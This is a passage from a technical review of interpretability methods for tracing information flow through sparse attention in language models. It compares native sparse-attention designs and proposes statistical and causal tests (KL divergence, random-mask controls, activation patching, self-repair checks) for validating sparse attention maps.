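Draye and colleagues don't consider this a failure, because they wanted to reorganise the computation into something simpler, not preserve it. But it limits what we can learn about the original model from their circuits. Barez and colleagues, who include Draye, take the small drop in performance as a sign that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. Given the low overlap, however, the original may well have relied on those links, and a week or more of training may have taught the model to work without them.

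The difference matters most for safety. If a researcher wants to know why a deployed model gave a harmful answer, a circuit from a retrained copy is at best a hypothesis about the deployed model. The copy could also have lost that behaviour, since average loss is not very sensitive to rare behaviours. The problem would go away if the sparse model were the one deployed.

### Models that select their own tokens

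Some models in use already attend sparsely. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the designs moved from fixed patterns, which ignore the text, to learned selection. Native Sparse Attention (NSA), from 2025, divides the text into blocks and learns which blocks each query should read. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, from later that year, selects individual tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek added it to an existing model by further training, and Zan and colleagues report that GLM-5, another large Chinese model, also uses it.

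In DeepSeek's design, a small extra module called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token s for each query token t:

I_ts = Σ_j w_tj ReLU(q_tj · k_s)

The sum runs over the indexer's own heads, each with its own query q and weight w, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary softmax attention over them. As with Stream's masks, every query must attend to at least one token.

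DeepSeek first freezes the model and trains the indexer to predict the sum of the attention heads' weights. Then the model and the indexer train together, each on its own loss. The model learns to work with the tokens the indexer selects, while the indexer keeps learning to imitate the model's attention.

Other companies use variations on this design:

| Design | What each query reads | Who shares the selection |
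| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,048 selected tokens | All heads in a layer |
| MiniMax-M3 | 16 blocks of 128 tokens, including its own block | Heads that share keys and values |
| LongCat | First 16 tokens, last 1,024, and about 1,000 selected | All heads in two layers |

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores a block by its highest-scoring token, as Stream does, but selects blocks separately for each query token. The paper reports that a 109-billion-parameter model with this design performs on par with one that uses full attention. LongCat's developer, the Chinese company Meituan, used its own design to train a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on texts of up to a million tokens.

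Because the selection is part of the model's real computation, we can be sure that attention at a given layer and position took nothing from tokens outside the selection. A Stream mask can't establish this about the ordinary run, where every link was available. But being selected doesn't show that a token contributed. The layer has to select a fixed number of tokens, so many of them probably contribute nothing.

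The selections are also far too large to serve as maps. A selection of 2,048 tokens is more than ten times the 192 that Stream keeps with k = 6. In a text of 128,000 tokens, it is still only 1.6%, similar to the share left by Stream's 97–99% pruning.

### What a native selection looks like

Zan and colleagues gave LongCat a text of about 6,000 tokens containing 78 nearly identical lines, each pairing a long random key with a random value. The text ended with a question asking for the value of one key. They examined which tokens LongCat selected for the question in layers 26 and 27, near the end of the network.

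Two regions stood out, the task description at the start and the line with the answer. For the question's tokens, the indexer selected 58% of the tokens in that line, compared with an average of 22% per line. These were mostly the key, the value and the words connecting them. The indexer had evidently learned to find the right passage among close copies of it, which was visible without comparing a failing run with a successful one.

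However, this is a single short text. A budget of 2,048 tokens covers about a third of it, and the average irrelevant line still had more than a fifth of its tokens selected. Someone who didn't already know where the answer was would have found the right line, but only by comparing selection rates across lines.

Zan and colleagues also compared the selected tokens with the 2,048 tokens that full attention would have weighted most. The two sets shared 56–66% of their tokens, depending on the layer, compared with about a third for a random selection. Even so, the selected tokens held 95–98% of the full attention weight.

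That figure is less impressive than it looks, because half of the budget goes to fixed positions. On a different set of documents, a version of the model with full attention gave about 83% of its attention weight to the first few tokens and the nearby text. If the same was true here, the indexer's own choices recovered roughly 70–90% of the remaining weight. That remaining weight is the part that matters for tracing, because it includes every link to distant text.

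### What shared selections hide

DeepSeek's indexer selects one set of tokens for all the heads in a layer. If one head in 32 puts all its weight on a planted fact and the others put none there, the fact gets 3% of the combined attention, which is probably enough for it to be selected. The selection then shows that the layer could read the fact, but not which head did. A head that spreads its weight thinly over tokens no other head attends to is likely to lose most of them.

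Making a separate selection for each group of heads narrows this down. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026), which follows NSA in sharing blocks within a group, points out that if each head in a group of g chose independently, the group could need up to g times as many entries from memory. Separate masks for each head would therefore be more useful to a researcher but less efficient.

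Some designs also share selections between layers. When Zan and colleagues let each layer of the full-attention model pick its own top tokens, neighbouring layers shared 57% of their choices, and the tokens one layer chose received 93% of the next layer's attention weight. LongCat therefore runs its indexer in every second layer and trains it to select tokens for both layers of the pair. Sharing among four layers measurably hurt LongCat's performance on long texts. *IndexCache* (2026) proposes similar reuse for DeepSeek's design and, according to Zan and colleagues, stays within 0.4% of the original scores with only a quarter of the indexers.

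Two layers that share a selection are hard to tell apart when tracing information flow. The needle line appears in the masks for both layer 26 and layer 27, but perhaps only one of them used it. The shared selection was also made before layer 26 added its output, so if that output made a new passage relevant, layer 27 could not select that passage in response.

Always-included positions also hide whether a head was idle. Every LongCat query reads the first 16 tokens, so a link to the sink appears regardless of what the head was doing. MiniMax's design doesn't guarantee the first block a place, but Lai and colleagues mention that nearly every query still selects a single early block. That block acts as the sink, and the indexer learned to select it.

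One way around the sharing is to rank the selected tokens by each head's own attention weights, which the model computes anyway. This would give one sparse mask per head and layer, made up of links the model actually used. For 100,000 tokens, the weights take about 205 million dot products per head, less than half of what Stream's search would need. The ranking is also exact, because it scores each selected token individually instead of using one block to represent its neighbours. Production code discards the weights as it goes, so Zan and colleagues had to recompute them with a separate implementation to draw their maps.

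We might also be able to find out why the indexer selected a token. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) points out that an indexer's score has much the same form as an attention score, since both compare directions in the layer's input. Query-key attributions might therefore work on indexers with small changes, such as leaving out the indexer heads that the ReLU sets to zero. They would show which features led the indexer to select a token, and the attention weights would show which heads then attended to it.

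## How can a sparse map be tested?

Whether a sparse map comes from pruning, retraining or a model's own selections, a researcher who reads it claims that certain links carried the information behind an output. The weakest tests of that claim only compare the model's output with and without the mask. Stronger tests compare the mask with others of the same size, or change what the links carry.

### The same tokens

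Rosser and colleagues accept a mask if the pruned run produces the same next two tokens as the dense run. They judged average perplexity impractical as a criterion because it is unclear at what level perplexity becomes unacceptable. In an ablation, perplexity fell and the number of matching tokens rose as k grew.

This gives the rule some support. But both measures improve with k, so they would be correlated even if the two-token match were a crude measure. Rosser and colleagues also don't say how often a mask that passes fails to reproduce the full output.

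The rule is lenient wherever the next tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a model could predict 70% of the tokens in a text from only the last few blocks. If these predictions were independent, a mask that kept only those blocks would pass the two-token test 49% of the time, but a 20-token test less than 0.1% of the time. Searching for the smallest k makes the problem worse, because each lucky pass moves the search toward smaller values.

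A match also doesn't reflect how confident the model was, but the KL divergence between the two runs' predictions does. The table shows two invented cases with two possible tokens, A and B.

| Dense run | Pruned run | Same top token? | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 0.90, B 0.10 | A 0.55, B 0.45 | Yes | 0.29 |
| A 0.51, B 0.49 | A 0.49, B 0.51 | No | 0.0008 |

The two-token rule accepts the first mask, although the prediction changed considerably, and rejects the second, although the prediction hardly changed. A researcher can also compute the divergence at every position of an existing text in one pruned pass, so a 10,000-token text gives 10,000 comparisons instead of two.

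Averaging the divergence over all positions would hide failures at the few tokens that depend on distant text. A better test would first find those tokens by comparing the dense run with a run limited to nearby text, then measure the divergence there. A small divergence would show that the pruned model makes the same predictions at those tokens, though it might still compute them differently.

### The same head output

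A stricter test compares what each head writes. Let r be a query's retained mass, the share of its full attention weight that falls on the kept keys. The head's full output o is then a mixture of two averages:

o = r h + (1 − r) t

Here h is the weighted average of the kept value vectors, which is exactly what the head outputs after pruning, and t is the weighted average of the dropped ones. Subtracting h from both sides gives the error:

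o − h = (1 − r)(t − h)

An average of several vectors can't be longer than the longest of them. If C is the length of the longest value vector, then h and t each have a length of at most C, and the distance between them is at most 2C. Therefore

‖o − h‖ ≤ 2(1 − r)C

When the retained mass r is 0.95, the head's output changes by at most a tenth of the length of the longest value vector. In the "sat" row, dropping the weakest link left r at 0.91. All the value vectors had length 1, so the output could change by at most 0.18, and it actually changed by 0.11.

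*A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound and the exact error formula for top-k selection. The derivation doesn't use the ranking of the keys, so it also covers masks from a search that misses some of the best blocks.

A mask can pass this test and still seriously change an individual head's output. Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its weight on an attention sink whose value is zero, and 0.05 on a key whose value has length C. If the mask keeps only the sink, the retained mass is 0.95 and the error is 0.05C, well within the bound. But the head's original output also had length 0.05C, so the mask has removed all of it. Researchers should therefore also compare the error with the length of the head's original output.

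Small errors can also add up. Gemma 3 1B has 92 heads in its 23 pruned layers. Suppose each head adds an error of 0.1 to the residual stream at one position. The total would be 9.2 if all the errors pointed the same way, and about 1 if their directions were unrelated. These errors also change the queries and keys in later layers. Raising one scaled score by 1 multiplies that key's weight by 2.7 before the softmax rescales the row. The bound assumes that both runs have the same queries, keys and values, which is true only in the first pruned layer.

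Rosser and colleagues don't report retained mass. A model of attention scores suggests how hard it would be to keep it high. If a query's scaled scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Tzachristas and colleagues find that the share of keys needed to lose at most ε of the weight is approximately

k/n ≈ Φ_c(σ + Φ⁻¹(ε))

where Φ_c(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and Φ⁻¹(ε) is the value it falls below with probability ε. To retain 95% of the weight, a head needs 74% of the keys if σ is 1, 36% if σ is 2, 9% if σ is 3, and 0.9% if σ is 4. Keeping 1–3% of the keys, as in the sparse maps of reasoning traces, would require a σ of about 3.5 to 4.

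Real scores may be more favourable. Tzachristas and colleagues found that scores in BERT had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and that some heads had very sharp peaks. They also describe searches that score only some of the keys and stop once they can guarantee a chosen retained mass. On average, these searches scored between a quarter and half as many keys as full attention. The tests used BERT and synthetic scores, so it's unclear how much such a search would save in a current model processing a long text.

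### Masks of the same size

If almost any mask of the same size preserves the output, we learn little from the chosen links. Two controls would check this. One keeps k randomly chosen key blocks for each query block. The other keeps the first block and the k − 1 most recent ones, including the query block itself.

The second control is especially important for reasoning traces, where k is often about three. With k at three, the control keeps only the first block, the current block and the one before it. If the model still produces the next two tokens, it didn't need a link to an earlier plan, so the match isn't evidence that the mask captured a thought anchor.

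A random mask can pass by luck. In the 1,000-token retrieval experiment, the last query block can attend to 32 blocks and keeps six, so a random mask keeps a given head's link to the planted fact 19% of the time. If any one of three heads could retrieve the fact, a random mask would keep at least one of their links 46% of the time. A researcher should therefore run many random masks.

Random masks can also fail for uninteresting reasons. If a mask drops the sink, idle heads write much more than usual. The chosen mask would then look good only because the control had damaged the model. A fairer control would keep the sink and the query's own block wherever the chosen mask does, and randomise only the remaining links.

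Rosser and colleagues report neither control, and no other published study appears to have run them on masks used for tracing. Similar controls exist for circuits. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) measure how closely a candidate circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, then test statistically whether it beats a chosen share of random circuits, such as 90%. The same approach would work for masks. If the chosen mask were no better than a random one, it would have a 1% chance of beating every one of 99 random masks. Random masks need no search, so each control run would take less compute than a run with Stream.

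As a related control, Franco and colleagues compared the signals traced by ACC++ with random ones. Removing the traced signals had a larger effect, even though it barely changed the residual stream (the cosine similarity was near 0.99).

A mask that beats random masks contains some links that are useful for the output. It may still contain many useless links, and the dense model may normally use links outside the mask.

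### Removing links from the dense run

The pruned run tests whether the kept links are sufficient. To test whether they are necessary, the researcher runs the model with full attention, removes one kept link or a group of them, and measures how much the output changes. This is called a knockout. Bogdan and colleagues did a coarse version of it in reasoning traces by suppressing attention to a whole sentence.

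The simplest way to remove a link is to set its score to minus infinity. But the softmax then raises the weights of all the other links, so the head does more than lose one source. Activation patching avoids this. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on the original text and on a matched text with a different answer, and save the internal activations from both.
2. Run the original text again, but replace one activation with its value from the matched text.
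3. Measure how far the output moves toward the other answer.

In a retrieval task, the two texts could contain different numbers of the same length, say 48213 and 70956. To patch a single link, the researcher would leave the attention weights unchanged and replace only the value vectors that one head reads from the needle's block. If the head carried the number, the output should move toward 70956. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues note in *MIB* (2025) that one argument for patching is that the replaced components only take values the model would produce, unlike components set to zero or altered with noise.

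Patching also allows a stricter test of sufficiency. The researcher could take the links that pruning would normally remove and patch them with values from the matched text, so that they favor the wrong number. If the model still answers correctly, the links in the sparse map are sufficient even when the other links carry opposing information.

Mueller and colleagues measure this kind of success as faithfulness:

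f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit patched, and ∅ is the model with every component patched. As an invented example, suppose m is 6 for the full model and −6 for the fully patched model. If m is 4.8 when only the dropped links are patched, then f = (4.8 + 6) / 12 = 0.9.

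*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* uses a milder test. Draye and colleagues fixed the heads outside a circuit at zero or at an average value, and reported whichever method gave the smaller circuit for each model. Neither value pushes the model toward a particular wrong answer, so the dropped heads could interfere less than they would if patched with values from a matched text.

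### When other heads repair the damage

A knockout can miss a necessary link because other heads compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was disabled, a later layer appeared to take over its function. A component's direct contribution to the output therefore matched the effect of removing it much less closely than one would expect.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of its training data. The study replaced each head's output with its output on other text, then looked at the 2% of tokens where the head normally contributed most to the correct next token. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the repair was incomplete, so removing them still caused a small but noticeable change in the logits.

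Suppose a head adds 2 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5 because later heads supply the other 1.5. The knockout alone would make the head's contribution look a quarter of its actual size. To detect this, the researcher can repeat the knockout with later heads frozen at their dense-run outputs, so they can't respond. A large difference between the two results is a sign of self-repair. Removing the links to the needle's block from all heads at once also helps, because fewer heads can then compensate.

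Self-repair can cause the opposite error in a pruned run. If the mask removes the link that normally carries the fact, a backup head may retrieve it instead. The mask then passes the test, even though the map shows a route that the dense model hardly used.

### Several sets that are each enough

More than one mask may pass even a demanding sufficiency test. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads a model needs for a task. They put a gate on each head, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output, and adjusted the gates to improve next-token prediction while leaving the model's weights unchanged. They then adjusted the gates twice more from a common starting point, once with a small pressure to open them and once with a small pressure to close them.

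| Role of the head | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facilitating | High | High |
| Interfering | Low | Low |
| Irrelevant | High | Low |

A facilitating head helps with the task, so its gate stays open under either pressure. An interfering head makes performance worse, so its gate stays closed. Nam and colleagues checked these roles by switching heads off one after another. Performance fell when they switched off facilitating heads, rose when they switched off interfering ones and stayed about the same for irrelevant ones.

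They ran the procedure with ten random seeds on each of three tasks, using four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the facilitating heads changed between runs.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

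The right-hand column overstates the variety, because random errors accumulate over ten runs. If every head had an independent 10% chance of looking important in each run, 65% would look important at least once. The left-hand column is better evidence. On the syntax task, about a quarter of heads across the four models counted as facilitating, so if the same heads had facilitated in every run, the left-hand column would show a similar share.

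Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sparse sub-circuits, each sufficient for a task, with little overlap between them. The gates in their study act on whole heads and whole datasets, so the result doesn't directly show that many different masks of links would work on one text, though it makes this likely.

Suppose a fact can reach the answer by either of two routes. A mask that keeps only one of them passes, whichever it is. Removing one route from the dense run changes little because the other remains, so the researcher has to remove both to show that the model needs at least one. Stream returns the same mask whenever it runs with the same settings, so repeating the search wouldn't reveal the second route. The researcher could instead forbid the long-range links in the first mask and search again. If a second mask also passes, the first is one of several possible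 explanations.

### Texts and models with known answers

None of these tests directly checks whether a method finds the right links. That requires a case where the links are already known. A planted fact provides one end of the route, and published circuits, which Franco and colleagues used to check ACC++, provide more of it.

Published circuits are an imperfect standard, however. Shi and colleagues tested six of them against three demanding criteria. Equivalence means the circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better on a random prompt. Independence means the performance of the model without the circuit is unrelated to that of the full model. Minimality means the circuit has no unnecessary edges.

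| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two hand-built circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Mary and John | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater than | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |

Shi and colleagues report that the circuits from trained models are still much better than random parts of the network. But if a method disagrees with the published Mary-and-John circuit, either the method or the circuit could be wrong.

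One test of minimality adds a random path to a circuit and then removes one of the new edges, which should have little effect. If removing an original edge has no larger effect, that edge is considered unnecessary. For two of the circuits tested, removing 20% of the edges made little difference. A top-k mask would almost certainly fail this test, because it keeps links even in idle heads.

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on equal terms. Its four tasks are Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each prompt comes with a fixed set of matched prompts for patching. The benchmark tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and gives each method two scores. The area under the faithfulness curve rewards finding components that help with the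 task. The area between that curve and 1 rewards matching the full model, including parts that hurt its performance.

These scores are less informative for tracing with a very sparse map, because the areas run over the share of edges kept and circuits with less than 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of the range. It helps to look at faithfulness at those small sizes as well.

MIB also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task, so researchers can check each edge directly. On this model, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. On the benchmark's tasks, the best methods were attribution, which estimates the effect of patching, and mask optimisation, which learns which edges to keep.

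Stream can't currently be tested on the MIB benchmark because MIB's edges connect heads and MLPs, while Stream's links connect blocks of text. A typical Mary-and-John prompt also fits inside one 32-token block, so Stream would have nothing to prune. With one-token blocks, a researcher could at least check whether the masks keep the links that known heads rely on.

The multiple-choice task would suit this well, since prompts such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" contain the answer. For long texts, we would need a model in which information takes a known route over thousands of tokens. We could train a small model to pass a fact through chosen positions, then check whether the masks recover each step.

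### Repeating the search

A link that reflects what the model did should still appear after small changes in the settings. The obvious settings to vary are k, the block size and the offset (where the blocks begin). Moving every boundary by 16 tokens puts some neighbouring sentences into different blocks, and a result that depends on the original boundaries is probably an artefact.

To compare two maps with different blocks, the researcher can convert their links back to pairs of tokens and measure the overlap. The overlap expected by chance depends on the number of links. Two random masks that each keep three of 94 blocks will share about 3% of their links, while two that keep six of 32 will share about 19%. Sinks and nearby blocks raise these figures, so it is best to leave them out and compare only the remaining long-range links.

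Rosser and colleagues measured time and memory at different values of k and block size, but they don't report whether the same links appeared each time. The receiver heads they found changed with the length of the text. Draye and colleagues ranked heads on single prompts and on averages over many prompts, and the results were largely consistent. The size of an ACC++ graph depends on the threshold, and Franco and colleagues leave finding a principled way to set it to future work.

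### Which tests the three methods passed

"Partly" in the table means that the researchers tested only some of the relevant links or components, or that the results were mixed.

| Test | Stream | Sparse post-training | ACC++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same output | Passed, on two tokens | Passed, on average loss | Not run |
| Same head output | Not run | Not run; most links differ from the original's | Not run |
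| Control of the same size | Not run | Not run | Passed, against random signals |
| Sufficiency | Passed, on two tokens | Passed, for 90% of the preference for the right answer | Not run |
| Necessity | Not run | Partly, by patching single heads | Partly, by removing some signals |
| Known answer | Partly, on planted facts | Partly, on induction heads | Passed, about as well as ACC |
| Stability | Failed for receiver heads; not run for links | Partly, across prompts | Not run |

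Stream was certain to pass both of its output tests, because its search for k stops only when a mask produces the two tokens. Similarly, Draye and colleagues kept adding heads until they reached 90%, so the informative result is how few heads they needed. ACC++ also lowers an attention weight below its threshold by construction, so the comparison with random signals matters more. Some tests are marked "not run" because the methods have different purposes. For example, ACC++ is used to explain why heads attend where they do in the unmodified model, so it has no pruned run to compare.

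### A protocol for one text

A researcher who wants to test a sparse map of a long text could proceed as follows, setting the limits for each step in advance:

1. Try the method on a text of similar length with a planted fact, and check that the map includes a route from the fact to the answer.
2. On the real text, run the mask made of the first and most recent blocks. Choose output tokens where its predictions differ clearly from the dense run's.
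3. Find the smallest k that keeps the KL divergence at those tokens below the limit. Record each head's retained mass, and its error relative to its own output.
4. Run 99 random masks that keep the same sinks and the query's own blocks. Continue only if the chosen mask has a lower divergence than at least 95 of them.
5. Patch the dropped links with values from a matched text, and check that the original answer survives.
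6. Knock out the long-range kept links in the dense run, first one at a time and then together. Repeat with later heads frozen, to detect self-repair.
7. Forbid those links and search again, in case another set is also sufficient.
8. Repeat the search with neighbouring values of k, another block size and shifted boundaries. Report the links that appear in most of the runs, along with the overlap expected by chance.
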